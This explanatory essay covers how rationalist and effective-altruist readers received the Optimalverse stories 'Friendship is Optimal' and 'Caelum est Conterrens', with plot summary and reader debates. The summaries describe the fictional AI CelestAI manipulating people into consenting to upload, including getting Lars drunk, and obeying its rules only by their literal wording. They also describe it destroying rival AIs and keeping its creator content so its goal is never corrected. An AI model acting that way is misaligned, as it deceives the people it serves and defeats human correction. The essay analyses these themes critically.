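# How rationalists and LessWrong readers received Chatoyance's Optimalverse fiction

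## The two stories and the community that read them

The Optimalverse is a shared fictional setting in which a game studio builds an artificial intelligence to run a My Little Pony game, and the AI ends up running nearly everything. A writer called Iceman created it in 2012 with the novella "Friendship is Optimal". Other fans then set their own stories there, including Chatoyance's novel "Caelum est Conterrens". Both stories feature CelestAI, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human at practically every mental task) whose purpose is to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". To do this, it offers people uploading, which the characters call emigration. It copies a person's mind into a computer, the body does not survive, and the person lives on as a pony in the virtual land of Equestria.

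Iceman's story had readers on LessWrong as well as among pony fans. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for people who want to reason better, and much of the discussion there has always been about AI and whether it might kill everyone. The site's readers, along with the blogs and meetups around it, make up the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same members. Effective altruists try to work out where money and working hours do the most good, and many consider AI a top priority.

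Fan fiction was respectable in these circles early on. In 2010 Yudkowsky began posting "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", a retelling in which Harry experiments on magic. It became the model for rational fiction, in which worlds have consistent rules and characters solve problems by reasoning the reader can follow. *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a set of brief notes on LessWrong, repeats two other users' observation that much writing about AI doom reads like good fan fiction, and that a major influx of worried people came through the Harry Potter novel and "Friendship is Optimal". This is an insider's impression rather than a survey, and "Friendship is Optimal" is by Iceman, not Chatoyance.

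The idea of uploading also appealed to LessWrong readers. *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death", and in this story nobody has to die. Like Iceman, another pony writer went to LessWrong for help. In the thread *Need help with an MLP fanfiction with a transhumanist theme* (transhumanists want to use technology to get past human limits such as ageing), commenters suggested reasons a pony might refuse to become an alicorn, the winged unicorn of the cartoon. One was that the pony would no longer belong to the race it had been all its life. Another was that a country might not last long if all its ponies could move the sun.

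Iceman shared a draft with LessWrong readers as an online document and asked them to edit it. On 13 November 2012, Iceman took the link down and submitted the story to FIMFiction, the largest archive of My Little Pony fan fiction, which holds over 150,000 stories according to the encyclopedia article *My Little Pony*. The story was up by the next day and came out in chunks. Iceman announced it on LessWrong and thanked everyone who had helped edit it. Readers don't need to know the cartoon to follow the story, because the show's main cast doesn't appear and CelestAI has little in common with the show's Princess Celestia beyond her looks and control of a sun.

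### How CelestAI works in Iceman's story

LessWrong readers in 2012 had terms for this kind of plot. A Friendly AI was a superintelligence whose goals matched what people would want on reflection, and an unfriendly AI was one whose goals did not. The stock example of an unfriendly AI is the paperclip maximizer, or Clippy, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible and takes people apart for the material. It does this without malice, because it acts to maximize its utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and that rule gives no weight to people.

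CelestAI is harder to classify because its goal does include people. It gives them much of what they value, but its goal is slightly wrong, so it is a nearly aligned AI. A reader in the thread *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another science-fiction setting, called Iceman's story a perfect example of getting a godlike AI wrong by only "the tiniest, most minuscule bit".

TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue storytelling devices, has the fullest account of the plot of *Friendship is Optimal*. The toy company Hasbro wants an online game for the cartoon's unexpected new fans and hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make it. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading AI experts. Loki, the AI she wrote for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, so the studio shut it down. She thinks her work is urgent because somebody else may build a worse AI. So she gives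 the new AI, CelestAI, the safe-sounding goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies, the themes of the licensed cartoon. She also forbids it to coerce anyone into uploading and requires it to get a person's spoken or written consent first.

CelestAI gets to know people through the game Equestria Online. It plays all the other characters and makes up their dialogue on the spot, which many players do not realise. David, who is lonely and has no luck with dating, stands up for a bullied pony called Butterscotch, and his character's kindness score rises by two. Nobody explains what the score measures, and it is there because people like to see numbers go up. Later CelestAI tells David that girls prefer bad boys and that people have lied to him about it all his life, which helps persuade him to emigrate. Iceman leaves open whether CelestAI's claim is true.

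Hanna's restrictions bind CelestAI only by their exact wording. To consent, a person must say the right words, but need not understand them or even be sober. Lars, who goes along with the emigration business for the money, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at an upload centre, apparently because CelestAI has put a large dose of alcohol into his blood. This makes him easier to persuade. When he objects that arranging events so that people give in is coercion, CelestAI replies that it does not fit the definition in its programming. CelestAI rarely lies outright, because lying would cause people to distrust it and careful phrasing usually gets it what it wants.

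Changes to the mind follow a similar pattern. Some come with the upload, so new arrivals can immediately walk on four legs and find ponies attractive. Residents have to ask for others. Lars spends a wretched first month as the pony Hoppy Times before he learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain so that he enjoyed it. He demands to know why it did not arrange for him to want the change. CelestAI just stares at him, and he realizes that it had used the wretched month to make him want it.

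Each emigrant lives in a shard, a portion of Equestria that CelestAI designs, along with its inhabitants, around that person. These made-to-order friends are part of what still troubles readers about the setting. David's shard has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Lars's has nearer a hundred. When David uploads, CelestAI gives Butterscotch her own neural network, which makes her a person in her own right. CelestAI keeps most of her remembered past but revises some of it, such as the constant bullying. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI values such ponies equally with humans. They are happy and they consent, but their consent is hard to weigh because they exist to please someone else and were given tastes that make them agreeable to that person.

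Outside Equestria, things get steadily worse. The terminally ill are often the first to leave, then people in essential but unsatisfying jobs go too, and those who stay have more and more reason to follow. CelestAI deletes Hanna's research from every server it can find, persuades programmers who might build a competitor to emigrate, and destroys a few rival AIs. One of them was about to release a plague that would have locked every human face into something like a smile, so Hanna's fear of other people's machines was reasonable. The last man on Earth dies without ever agreeing to upload. Soon afterwards, CelestAI begins turning the planet and every animal on it into computing hardware, then moves on to the Milky Way and other galaxies. Its goal covers only what its programming defines as human, so alien species that don't fit the definition die. One species with six limbs happens to fit and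 gets the same invitation that people got.

Hanna's tiny error was to specify whose values count and how to satisfy them without limiting what CelestAI could do to everything else. Nobody inside a shard would notice. Gwern Branwen observed in the review *MLP* that readers of Iceman's story split about evenly over whether it describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, according to TV Tropes, and later retracted some of its argument.

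Emigrants do not age, and a pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital. CelestAI lets a person die permanently only if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values, which hardly ever happens. After hundreds of millions of years, most people are still not bored. Iceman allows for more than one way of managing this. A pony can have boredom removed from its mind, or CelestAI can enlarge the mind, including memory and intelligence, where that would satisfy the pony's values. With the first change, someone who loves puzzles can enjoy the same ones forever. With the second, the puzzles get harder as the solver becomes more capable, and after enough time the solver may have little in common with the person who consented. In either case, the person who has to consent is the one at the start, who has lived a few decades and cannot picture any of this.

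### Síofra and the PonyPad

The protagonist of "Caelum est Conterrens" is Síofra, whom Chatoyance's blurb describes as a middle-aged woman enamoured of Equestria Online. She has to face what permanent emigration means, and the blurb questions whether she can understand it at all and whether she can trust the AI. The first doubt is no obstacle under Hanna's rules, because CelestAI needs Síofra to agree but not to understand. Iceman covers everything from the signing of the contract to the consumption of galaxies and moves between several characters, while Chatoyance goes more slowly and stays with Síofra.

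The early chapters are about Síofra's home life. She brings home a PonyPad, the tablet on which people play the game, and Chatoyance works a section of its user manual into the prose, including a promise of no in-app purchases. Síofra's kitchen counters fill up with instant noodles and her work suffers. The game has a pause button, which is odd in an online world that many people share. Chatoyance explained to a puzzled reader that pausing makes the player's character untouchable while the world carries on, which is useful for bathroom breaks. At one point CelestAI tells Síofra to go to bed, as a kind friend might. None of these scenes is threatening, but each gives CelestAI a slightly larger place in Síofra's life.

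The title *Caelum Est Conterrens* means "Heaven is terrifying", a phrase also used in English by an eerie electronic fan song that TV Tropes lists under Iceman's story. A reader objected to an earlier form, "Conterentem", because *caelum* is a neuter noun and the word after "is" should be in the nominative, and proposed "Caelum Est Conterens". Chatoyance admitted to rusty Latin, asked about word order and worried about having to redo the cover art. The second *r* in the final title changes its meaning, since *conterrens* comes from a verb meaning to terrify, while the reader's *conterens* comes from one meaning to grind down.

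Chatoyance began posting the novel "Caelum est Conterrens" on FIMFiction soon after Iceman's story came out, probably in the last weeks of 2012, since one reader of the first chapter was glad to have it for winter break. Iceman had given other writers permission to use the setting and opened a group on the site for their stories. Around 2019, Ponyfeather Publishing (2021), a press for pony fiction, was planning a printed collection and asked the group which stories mattered most to the setting. The answers included "Caelum est Conterrens", but the press left it out of the resulting anthology, "Badge Granted", published in 2021, because nearly all the favourites were novels and would not fit in one volume. Iceman's novella was too short to meet the press's 50,000-word minimum by itself, so it appeared with fourteen other works.

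### What the first readers said

The surviving comments on the archived page of "Caelum est Conterrens" come from FIMFiction users who read the opening chapters as they appeared. Many already admired Chatoyance's earlier work, and few complained about more than details. The comments show what people who knew Iceman's story expected from a second author, but they are poor evidence of what rationalists thought of the finished novel.

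Several readers thought Chatoyance's story was broader in scope than Iceman's. One said the first chapter promised "a much grander journey than the original ever did". Another said it filled a gap in Iceman's story by showing how normal players get so involved that they consider emigrating. A third had been thinking of writing an Optimalverse story and now feared it would look silly in comparison. Readers also checked Chatoyance's details against the original. One pointed out that Iceman's PonyPad costs only fifty dollars and comes with a monthly fee, and complained that a wireless controller running on AA batteries would be a nuisance.

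Their main concern was CelestAI's character. One reader, who had found Iceman's story compelling because the AI stayed faithful to its programming, worried that Chatoyance would make it depart from that programming to suit the plot. A commenter who claimed to have written "Friendship is Optimal", so presumably Iceman, shared the worry but then partly withdrew it. The commenter said that an AI like this one would tailor its voice to Síofra, and agreed that the first story could fairly be criticized for having CelestAI talk to everybody in much the same way. In the commenter's view, a different speaking voice was fine as long as CelestAI followed its programming to its logical conclusion.

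One reader, Speven Dillberg, found the first chapter creepy. Another, Listic, asked whether that feeling had only carried over from Iceman's story. Dillberg conceded that it might have, but pointed to the moment when CelestAI pronounces Síofra's name correctly on the first try. The name is Irish, pronounced roughly SHEE-fra, and few English speakers could work that out from the spelling. Listic saw nothing sinister in this, since a player accepts whatever a game does and wants to be entertained. Síofra is also a player, and at that point she has no more reason than Listic to be suspicious.

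## Whether readers saw CelestAI's world as heaven or hell

Gwern Branwen, who reported the even split among readers in *MLP*, also quotes one reader whose view Branwen considers typical. That reader thought the world of Iceman's story "would be hell" but still better than ours. Branwen names Chatoyance's novel in the same sentence, as the story that came next, but doesn't say how readers received it. Branwen didn't survey anyone, so the split is one observer's impression, written down years after the stories came out. TV Tropes gives it a little support, noting that some people needed to be told that Iceman's story is cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment.

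Quite a few LessWrong commenters hold some version of the quoted reaction, but they argue about Iceman's story, or just about CelestAI, without mentioning Chatoyance's story. Their arguments apply to Síofra's situation only as far as she faces the same AI with the same goal.

### Better than what?

People compare CelestAI's world with the present world, with one in which a paperclip maximizer has killed everyone, or with whatever a friendly AI would have built instead, often without saying which. This is why "Hell, but better than today" can make sense even though it sounds like a contradiction.

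Suppose two readers score four futures from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented and only there for the arithmetic.

| Future | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly AI takes over | 100 | 100 |
| CelestAI takes over | 40 | 40 |
| The present world carries on | 30 | 60 |
| A paperclip maximizer kills everyone | 0 | 0 |

The first reader can sincerely mean both halves of the quoted reaction, because CelestAI's world scores 10 points higher than the present but 60 points lower than the world a friendly AI would have delivered. A person might well call it hell to permanently lose more than half of what was possible.

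The second reader thinks CelestAI's world is worse than today's, but might accept it anyway if today's world isn't going to last. Say that somebody is about to build a superintelligence, with a 20% chance that it is friendly and an 80% chance that it kills everyone. That gamble is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 points, half of the 40 that CelestAI offers. The second reader should prefer CelestAI unless the chance of a friendly AI is above 40%. So two people who agree on every detail of life in Equestria can still disagree about whether to want it, because they disagree about how likely a friendly AI is.

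One LessWrong commenter reasoned much like this when explaining why Iceman's story had seemed utopian to them. They would take CelestAI's world over the present one. They thought it would make them compromise on fewer of their values than what they expected to happen otherwise, though they didn't claim it was the best possible world. They also recommended dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia" from the argument. Their opponent, who found the story dystopian, agreed that people waste a lot of time on definitions.

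In 2022, Iceman joked about the forecasting question in the LessWrong comments on a short story by Branwen, in which an AI gets the idea of being Clippy from text that people had put online. Iceman posted a mock announcement to any AI that might one day train on the page. He called Clippy an amusing fiction and said CelestAI was likelier to come into existence, because the internet has more discussion of My Little Pony than of paperclips and because more people would try to build CelestAI. He also linked to transcripts of the show for any AI that couldn't process video yet.

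The point about the amount of pony text is a joke, but the other point has some merit. Hardly anyone wants a universe full of paperclips, while many people would like a kind machine that gives them what they value. That preference may affect what people attempt, but it isn't evidence of what they would get. The user jbash answered more or less seriously that "CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome as possibilities go". jbash could live with CelestAI and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good, so the praise was only relative to the alternatives jbash had in mind.

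How much the aliens matter also depends on what CelestAI's world is compared with. A contributor to TV Tropes asks how many civilizations CelestAI has destroyed by the end of Iceman's story, and how many more it will destroy as it harvests all the matter in the universe. Compared with the present, that is an enormous loss and could outweigh everything humans gain. The loss mostly cancels out if the alternative is a paperclip maximizer, which would have destroyed the aliens too.

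### The case against CelestAI's world

Some readers think the emigrants die. One LessWrong commenter called uploading that destroys the brain murder or suicide, since the person goes to sleep and somebody else wakes up in the computer. If that's right, CelestAI belongs at the bottom of the table next to Clippy, because the people who signed up aren't alive to enjoy Equestria.

Others replied that it is like going to sleep and waking up as usual. One offered a thought experiment in which you discover that every midnight something deletes you and instantly puts a copy in your place. You go on a drinking binge, since the copy will be the one to suffer for it, and the next day you wake up with a terrible hangover that feels just like any other. Are you still the same person? The copy would feel this way whichever side was right, so the thought experiment can't settle the matter. People who like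 CelestAI's world have to assume that the copy is them, and mostly they do so without much argument. The poster in the *Friendship is Optimal* thread on the science-fiction forum dismisses the worry as "wibbling".

The consent to upload is also questionable, because a superhuman persuader works on people before they agree. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI is gaining enough influence over the real world to arrange events so that almost anyone would say yes, however reluctant they were at first. It also keeps trying after every refusal. The LessWrong user who found the story dystopian described the emptying of the Earth as a race to the bottom that ends with nobody left to object. Someone's agreement to a deal is normally some evidence that the deal is good for them, but here it is very weak evidence, because CelestAI could have got them to agree to a bad deal too.

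Some people reply by judging the outcome separately from CelestAI's methods. The same critic predicted that readers who fully accept a simulated copy as themselves would tend to think the story ends well, even though they dislike those methods.

One LessWrong commenter took a different view, treating CelestAI's world as a dystopia in a discussion of another fictional superintelligence. A user had adapted the epilogue of "Worth the Candle", a very long web novel by Alexander Wales, because it was the best utopian story they had ever read. In it, a being called the Authority takes over the world and sends each person an assistant to explain. The Authority is far more scrupulous than CelestAI. It doesn't read minds without permission, and the assistants can't lie. The commenter still said the story was "just Friendship is Optimal" without the ponies that make the dystopia obvious. They wrote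 that power was happening to people, and that "consent" meant verbally agreeing to let it continue.

Another commenter answered that power had been happening to them for almost their entire existence, and that what matters is whether the power is moral or trusted. That's a fair point, but CelestAI, unlike governments and employers, can work out which words will make a particular person give in. A third commenter asked what a better approach would look like once a superintelligence exists. Someone replied that they would rather be the superintelligence than have it happen to them, which is honest but couldn't work for all eight billion people.

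The ponies bother readers less than might be expected. In the 2022 thread, one commenter argued that CelestAI's real objective is to satisfy human values, that "through friendship and ponies" was an inaccurate summary of it, and that anyone who didn't want to spend eternity as a pony could stay human. The commenter cited Hasbro's "Equestria Girls" films, which have humans in them, and another Optimalverse story, and concluded that "friendship is optional".

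One reply was a fake encyclopedia entry in which the show's creator ruled that humans were never part of her Equestria. The next said it was hate speech to call humans worse than ponies, and appealed to the death of the author, the critical doctrine that a writer's intentions don't determine what a work means. The exchange is silly, but it raises a real difficulty, because whether billions of people keep their hands would depend on how an AI interpreted one word in a toy company's slogan. The second reply also asked for a kinder CelestAI than the one in Iceman's novella, where emigrants do become ponies.

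Some people would choose the pony world anyway. In *MLP*, Branwen calls the cartoon's own setting "a utopia people actually want to live in", largely because its characters keep growing, for example by opening shops and getting over their social anxiety. Another LessWrong user suspected that non-fans would miss most of what made Iceman's future inspiring or fun. The reply was that ponies are useful because they are strange enough to be someone else's wish fulfilment. Readers who have never wanted to be ponies can judge the offer with more detachment.

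The friends CelestAI makes to order are harder to excuse. The poster in the *Friendship is Optimal* thread was horrified that CelestAI creates thinking beings as instruments for satisfying other people, without first checking whether those people's values are sane or ethical. A contributor to TV Tropes asks what would stop a psychopath from torturing such beings for eternity, as long as it vaguely counted as friendship and ponies. Iceman's statement that CelestAI values the ponies it creates as much as humans partly answers this, because torture wouldn't satisfy the values of a victim who hates it. But CelestAI could design a victim that doesn't mind being tortured, and valuing that victim equally wouldn't protect it.

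The Authority in Wales's story provides company differently. It can supply ’spians, actors who look and behave like people but who commenters think have no inner life. This avoids creating anyone for someone else's benefit, but a person who wants real friends doesn't get them from ’spians. One commenter still welcomed the idea, because people like to help and a utopia would otherwise contain nobody who needs it. *Varieties of Doom* treats CelestAI's custom friends as a remedy for a related problem, living beside a machine that is better than you at everything.

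Finally, nobody can correct CelestAI's goal once it is set. Hanna, who wrote it, ends up in Equestria as Princess Luna, and a TV Tropes contributor points out that one of her strongest values by then is not having "screwed up royally". CelestAI can satisfy that value like any other, so it has every reason to keep the person best placed to spot the mistake content about it. The same contributor wonders whether a resident who worried about the outside universe would just get a comforting illusion.

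### How near is nearly aligned?

The usual defence on this last point is that the outcome could have been much worse. The poster in the *Friendship is Optimal* thread had plenty of complaints about CelestAI but thought humanity in the story got "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because amateur attempts to build a god mostly end in something nastier. In the story, most of the species survives as minds recognizably descended from the people they used to be, and those minds get what they value.

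If it took that much luck, CelestAI is a poor guide to nearly aligned AIs in general. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a LessWrong post that isn't about either story, argues that an AI that is almost a friendly AI (FAI) can be more dangerous than one whose makers never tried to make it friendly. Its example is an AI that truly loves mankind but concludes, through reasoning too long for people to follow, that mankind is like an old, sick dog and should be put down. So it makes a virus that keeps everyone intensely happy until they die.

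That AI's victims end up dead, as a paperclip maximizer's would, though they are happier beforehand. Cases where people survive are more worrying. A paperclip maximizer has no use for a living person, but an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people value has a reason to keep them alive and do things to them, possibly for a very long time. Some of those outcomes would score well below zero on the scale in the table.

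The LessWrong user who found Iceman's story dystopian tried to show this with a fictional dialogue. A man called B agrees to upload on condition that the process leaves his body alive. A week later, his copy is living happily in a simulation, and the AI comes back to kill the original because it could use the atoms in his body to give the copy eons of pleasure. It can't do this without B's permission, so it truthfully tells him about copies of him that will suffer unless he gives it. The AI obeys every explicit command and never lies, but B still loses. The user concluded that B's preferences conflict with each other. B wants something different from what he wanted when he signed up, his copy wants something else again, and the AI has to choose which preference to satisfy.

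One commenter accepted all this but said people should probably aim for something like it anyway, since AI development was mostly inevitable and far worse outcomes existed. The second reader in the table prefers CelestAI to a gamble, but that means CelestAI exactly as Iceman wrote her. Someone who set out to build CelestAI would also be gambling, because the AI could turn out slightly different.

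### The trillionth year

The user who adapted "Worth the Candle" introduced the adaptation with a list of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" fiction and essays. The list includes Iceman's story but not Chatoyance's. Inclusion isn't much of an endorsement, since the list also has a story called "Failed Utopia #4-2".

In a later chapter of the adaptation, people in the Authority's heavens go on "deep dives" into simulations with their memories edited. One commenter was disturbed by how much this appealed to them. They took it as an admission that utopia can never be enough without serious editing of minds or memories, because merely knowing that you live in one takes away the meaning. They also complained that the story covers less than a human lifetime, when the real challenge is "making your trillionth year worthwhile". They considered "Friendship is Optimal" the best depiction of that challenge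 they knew, though an incomplete one.

Iceman's ponies can have their boredom removed or their minds enlarged. Forgetting is another way to deal with boredom, and arguably a gentler one. If the memories return afterwards, the diver can judge whether the dive was worth it. A pony who has lost the capacity for boredom will report being satisfied, but its earlier self, who might have complained, no longer exists.

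### A heaven that terrifies

This unease may prove nothing about whether CelestAI's world is a heaven or a hell. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), published more than three years before Iceman's story, argues that a good future would disturb us because it was good. ("Eutopia" means a good place, where "utopia" means no place.) If Benjamin Franklin were brought to the early 21st century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects people today to react the same way to a future that goes well, even if it hides no dark secret. He thinks most fictional utopias are dull because writers try to make them comforting.

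Yudkowsky tested the idea by inventing a better world in which he would feel out of place. It had no textbooks, and talking about science in public was as rude as spoiling a film. After a while he found the world so seductive that he had to make a serious effort to pull away.

*Caelum est Conterrens*, "Heaven is terrifying", could almost be a Latin translation of Yudkowsky's title, but his argument explains only half the fear. Chatoyance's blurb asks whether Síofra can hope to understand permanent emigration, which is exactly Franklin's position. It also asks whether she can trust the AI. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address that question, because distrust of a persuader is different from shock at something new, and the argument sets aside evil means to a good end and considers only the good outcome. Yudkowsky also warns against reasoning that something must be right because it shocks people,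 since very few discomforts come from things getting better.

If Franklin lived among us for a few years and came round to our world, his approval would be some evidence in its favor, but a new pony's approval of Equestria is much weaker evidence because CelestAI adjusted the pony's brain on arrival. Yudkowsky also suspected that an imagined world becomes a trap when it fits a single person too well, and a shard is built to fit one person that closely. His earlier, more sober proposals for the future had been "everything voluntary, with clearly lighted exit signs". People enter Equestria voluntarily, but they can leave only by persuading CelestAI to let them die.

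The first readers of Chatoyance's opening chapters were frightened long before any character entered CelestAI's world. "I'm frightened... and yet I have no idea why", wrote one. Another said that Chatoyance's CelestAI "continues to terrify", and a third found it "so manipulative and not". At that point they had read only about a woman playing a game on a tablet and an AI being nice to her. One reader guessed from the cover picture that Síofra would regret her decision, while another, who knew Chatoyance's earlier work, felt sure things would turn out okay for her.

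## Where recommendation lists place Chatoyance beside Iceman

Many of the people who commented on Síofra's first evenings with the PonyPad already knew Iceman's story. LessWrong readers could also hear about the Optimalverse from each other in the site's monthly thread for recommending books, films, music and fan fiction. The *January 2013 Media Thread* opens with its writer's reason for having one, which is that LessWrong's ideas had made some popular entertainment harder to enjoy and suggestions from other members helped.

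Rationalists have no official canon. The nearest thing is LessWrong's library page, and a commenter on another forum called Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel "kind of the top of the canon" because the library links to it. For most other works there are only rougher signs, such as a story appearing repeatedly in different people's lists, people recommending it to newcomers, or people mentioning it without explanation because they assume everyone has read it. These signs can conflict, since there isn't much point in recommending a story that everybody already knows.

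Iceman's story does fairly well by these signs, while Chatoyance's novel appears mostly as an unnamed part of the setting, if at all.

### A ranking on the Effective Altruism Forum

The most detailed ranking comes from a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, who admits to having spent "far too much time" on rationalist fiction. It lists 17 long works of rational fiction, 11 long works close to the genre, and 11 entries for short stories and novellas. Each category runs roughly from "incredible" to "good", so even the last entry is a recommendation. The member readily acknowledges that the order reflects personal taste.

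"Friendship is Optimal" is seventh on the list of long works of rational fiction, four places below Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and ahead of well-known works such as "Unsong", Scott Alexander's novel about kabbalah. In the comments, the list's author named fanatical worldbuilding and characters who reason well as marks of the genre.

"Friendship is Optimal (spinoff stories)" is second among the short works, a high place for fan fiction about fan fiction. It is four places above Gwern Branwen's story about Clippy, under which Iceman posted the mock announcement to future AIs. Three stories by Yudkowsky are last in the category.

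The entry gives no titles or authors, so it is unclear whether it includes Chatoyance's novel "Caelum est Conterrens". There are many candidates. According to TV Tropes, Iceman's permission to use the setting led to a large amount of fan fiction, and five of the resulting works or series have their own pages on the wiki. These include "Caelum est Conterrens", "Always Say No" and "The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat".

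The length categories don't settle whether the spinoffs on the list include Chatoyance's "Caelum est Conterrens." It is a novel, so strictly it doesn't belong among short stories and novellas, but the list also puts Iceman's novella under long stories. The list may group all the spinoffs together regardless of length, or it may refer only to shorter ones that Chatoyance didn't write. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the list ranks Chatoyance's novel second.

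Grouping the stories this way also makes it harder to find any particular author. The entry just above the spinoffs, "Most of Alicorn's work", is grouped by author, and the list's author adds that Alicorn is the best rationalist fiction writer currently working. That entry gives readers a name to look up, whereas the spinoffs entry gives them Iceman's title and leaves them to find out who else wrote in the setting. A reader who finds and enjoys "Caelum est Conterrens" will still see the setting credited on the list.

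One commenter objected that the list was too long to be useful and suggested cutting it to two or three works per category. The list's author replied that readers who wanted a shorter list could take the first couple of items in each category, but that most people would do better to skim the summaries and pick whatever sounded interesting. Oddly, a reader who took the first two items in each category would get the Optimalverse spinoffs without the original story.

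### What to give a beginner

In 2013 a LessWrong user was compiling readings to introduce people to the risks of AI, and a commenter proposed "Friendship is Optimal" as "about the right mix of 'almost right'". The user doubted that people who weren't fans of the cartoon would enjoy it. The commenter replied that the ponies were somebody else's wish fulfilment. The commenter also thought that Iceman had written for a general audience, and that the story's appeal was closer to that of The Sims or World of Warcraft, which many people who have never seen the show play.

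The commenter conceded that the full story was probably wrong for the purpose and suggested using only chapter six, as a contrast to Stuart Armstrong's short story "Just Another Day in Utopia".

The same commenter's view of how to introduce newcomers to AI risk may explain the retreat. The commenter thought newcomers could more easily follow an argument that somebody may build an AI with general intelligence and that it may be destructive than one that also has the AI rapidly making itself far more intelligent. Even if that extra step is very likely, it is one more strange idea to accept. The commenter wanted to begin with dangers that don't depend on runaway self-improvement, then bring it in later to show that things could be even worse. The commenter's example of what to avoid in an introduction was an AI that takes Jupiter apart to make smiley faces. In Iceman's story, CelestAI takes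 the Earth apart to run Equestria, and a newcomer has to accept uploading as well.

Chatoyance's opening chapters might suit this advice better. They feature a woman, a tablet and a lot of instant noodles, and CelestAI does little that a newcomer would find hard to believe. But they begin a long novel, which is a lot to read for someone who only wants to know what the worry is about. Neither person in the exchange mentioned the novel.

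*What are some good books about AI safety*, an introductory article on AISafety.info for the same kind of reader, covers mostly non-fiction but recommends three works of fiction. Max Harms's "Crystal Trilogy" follows an AI made of several minds in one body. "The Number" is about an AI that takes over the world to make a number go up. The article includes Vernor Vinge's "A Fire Upon the Deep" partly because it influenced the people who started the field. Neither Optimalverse story appears. The article mentions that most fiction about misaligned AI consists of short stories but doesn't name any, and a list of books is unlikely to include something published on a pony fan site.

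The lists also use different criteria. The Effective Altruism Forum list ranks stories by how good its author thinks they are. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) collects stories to help people think about the future of AI. It generally includes a work if enough of it is plausible or "correctly evocative". Its ratings combine realism, ease of reading and whether the story conveys a useful intuition, so a dull story with a realistic AI could score higher than a wonderful one about magic. It describes these ratings as "very rough and probably not consistent".

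### The media threads

LessWrong's media threads are closer to ordinary conversation. The one for December 2012, the month after Iceman's story came out, survives under the title of its first comment, *Working out SF consequences*. The commenter asks what would happen if people could visit convincing simulations of fictional characters such as Captain Kirk. Elsewhere in the thread, an anime fan jokes about making a deal with an unfriendly AI if it would support "interdimensional marriage". CelestAI offers more or less this in Iceman's story, but nobody in the thread mentions the story.

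The thread is too small to show that the story hadn't caught on yet, and Iceman had already given the story its own LessWrong post about three months earlier. The thread also had no section for fan fiction. Someone suggested adding one and put it to a poll, and the January thread had it.

The new section didn't immediately fill up with My Little Pony stories. In January the discussion was about "Prince of the Dark Kingdom", a 1.14-million-word Harry Potter story that one member had read in about a week. In the *March 2013 Media Thread*, someone recommended a story they had co-written about Hermione and the young Voldemort. The fan fiction section of the *April 2013 Media Thread* is empty.

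Fan fiction could appear under other headings, so an empty section doesn't mean that nobody recommended any that month. In the April thread, a link to a fan story based on the anime "Puella Magi Madoka Magica" appeared under television and film, with only the words "Relevant fanfic, for those interested". A few months later, two members disagreed about whether anyone had recommended that story before. One had searched the site and found nothing, while the other found several earlier mentions, including the April link. They eventually realized that the first had been looking for something "a little meatier", such as a whole post or at least a plot summary. By that stricter standard, many stories that people on LessWrong knew and shared would not count as recommended.

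The argument took place in the *August 2013 Media Thread*, which also has the best evidence for the Optimalverse's standing. A member who had been reading a lot of pony fiction posted eleven favourites, but left out the Optimalverse and another pony story, "Mortal", because they assumed that "no-one here needs to be told" about them.

The member didn't choose all eleven on merit, calling two of them "not very good, narratively" and including them for their unusual themes, among them opposition to death. Leaving out the Optimalverse was a compliment, because the member assumed others had already read it, but this was one person's guess, and a keen reader of pony fiction is likely to overestimate how many people had. Still, nobody in the fan fiction section asked what the Optimalverse was.

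In the same thread, one member recommended "Metagame", a novel by Sam Landstrom in which an almost-friendly AI has taken over the world and turned human life into a game. People who score enough points win immortality. The member didn't expect others to know the novel, and wrote three paragraphs about its premise, the flaws in its prose and the AI's mistaken idea that human flesh is special. The pony reader used only one word for the Optimalverse, which has a similar premise.

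"The Optimalverse" refers to the setting, though, so someone who uses the term might have read Iceman's novella, Chatoyance's novel, both, or a dozen other stories. By August 2013 the setting had evidently grown beyond its first story, at least for this reader, and "Caelum est Conterrens" was one of the stories in it. The comment doesn't show whether LessWrong members in general had read that one.

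A recommendation from Yudkowsky could have mattered more than any of this, judging by the January thread, where the reader of "Prince of the Dark Kingdom" had started it after "Eliezer's quasi-recommendation". Members also kept track of his other tastes. In August, one pointed out that he was a fan of the Japanese visual novel "Fate/stay night", and the pony reader joked that a collaborative story called "MLP Loops" made their mental model of him "flee screaming into the night". Nobody in the fan fiction sections credits Yudkowsky with recommending either Optimalverse story, though he may well have done so elsewhere.

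### How the two stories compare

The table covers the recommendation lists and threads, but only the fan fiction sections of the January, March and April threads.

| List or thread | Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" | Chatoyance's "Caelum est Conterrens" |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum list | Seventh of 17 long works | No title; possibly among the "spinoff stories" |
| LessWrong list of utopian fiction | Yes | No |
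| 2013 exchange about introductions to AI risk | One commenter's suggestion | No |
| AISafety.info | No | No |
| *Working out SF consequences* | No | No |
| *January*, *March* and *April 2013 Media Threads* | No | No |
| *August 2013 Media Thread* | Setting only | Setting only |

Chatoyance's title doesn't appear in the right-hand column. The clearest mention of it by a rationalist is in Branwen's *MLP*, a review of the cartoon. One sentence there names both stories but doesn't recommend either.

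None of the people who made these lists said why they left Chatoyance out, so the omission doesn't show that they disliked the novel. They may not have read it, or they may have thought that anyone who liked Iceman's story would find the other stories in the setting without help. Length could also be a factor. The commenter who put the Harry Potter novel at the top of the canon told unsure readers to start with something shorter, and Iceman's story is the shorter of these two.

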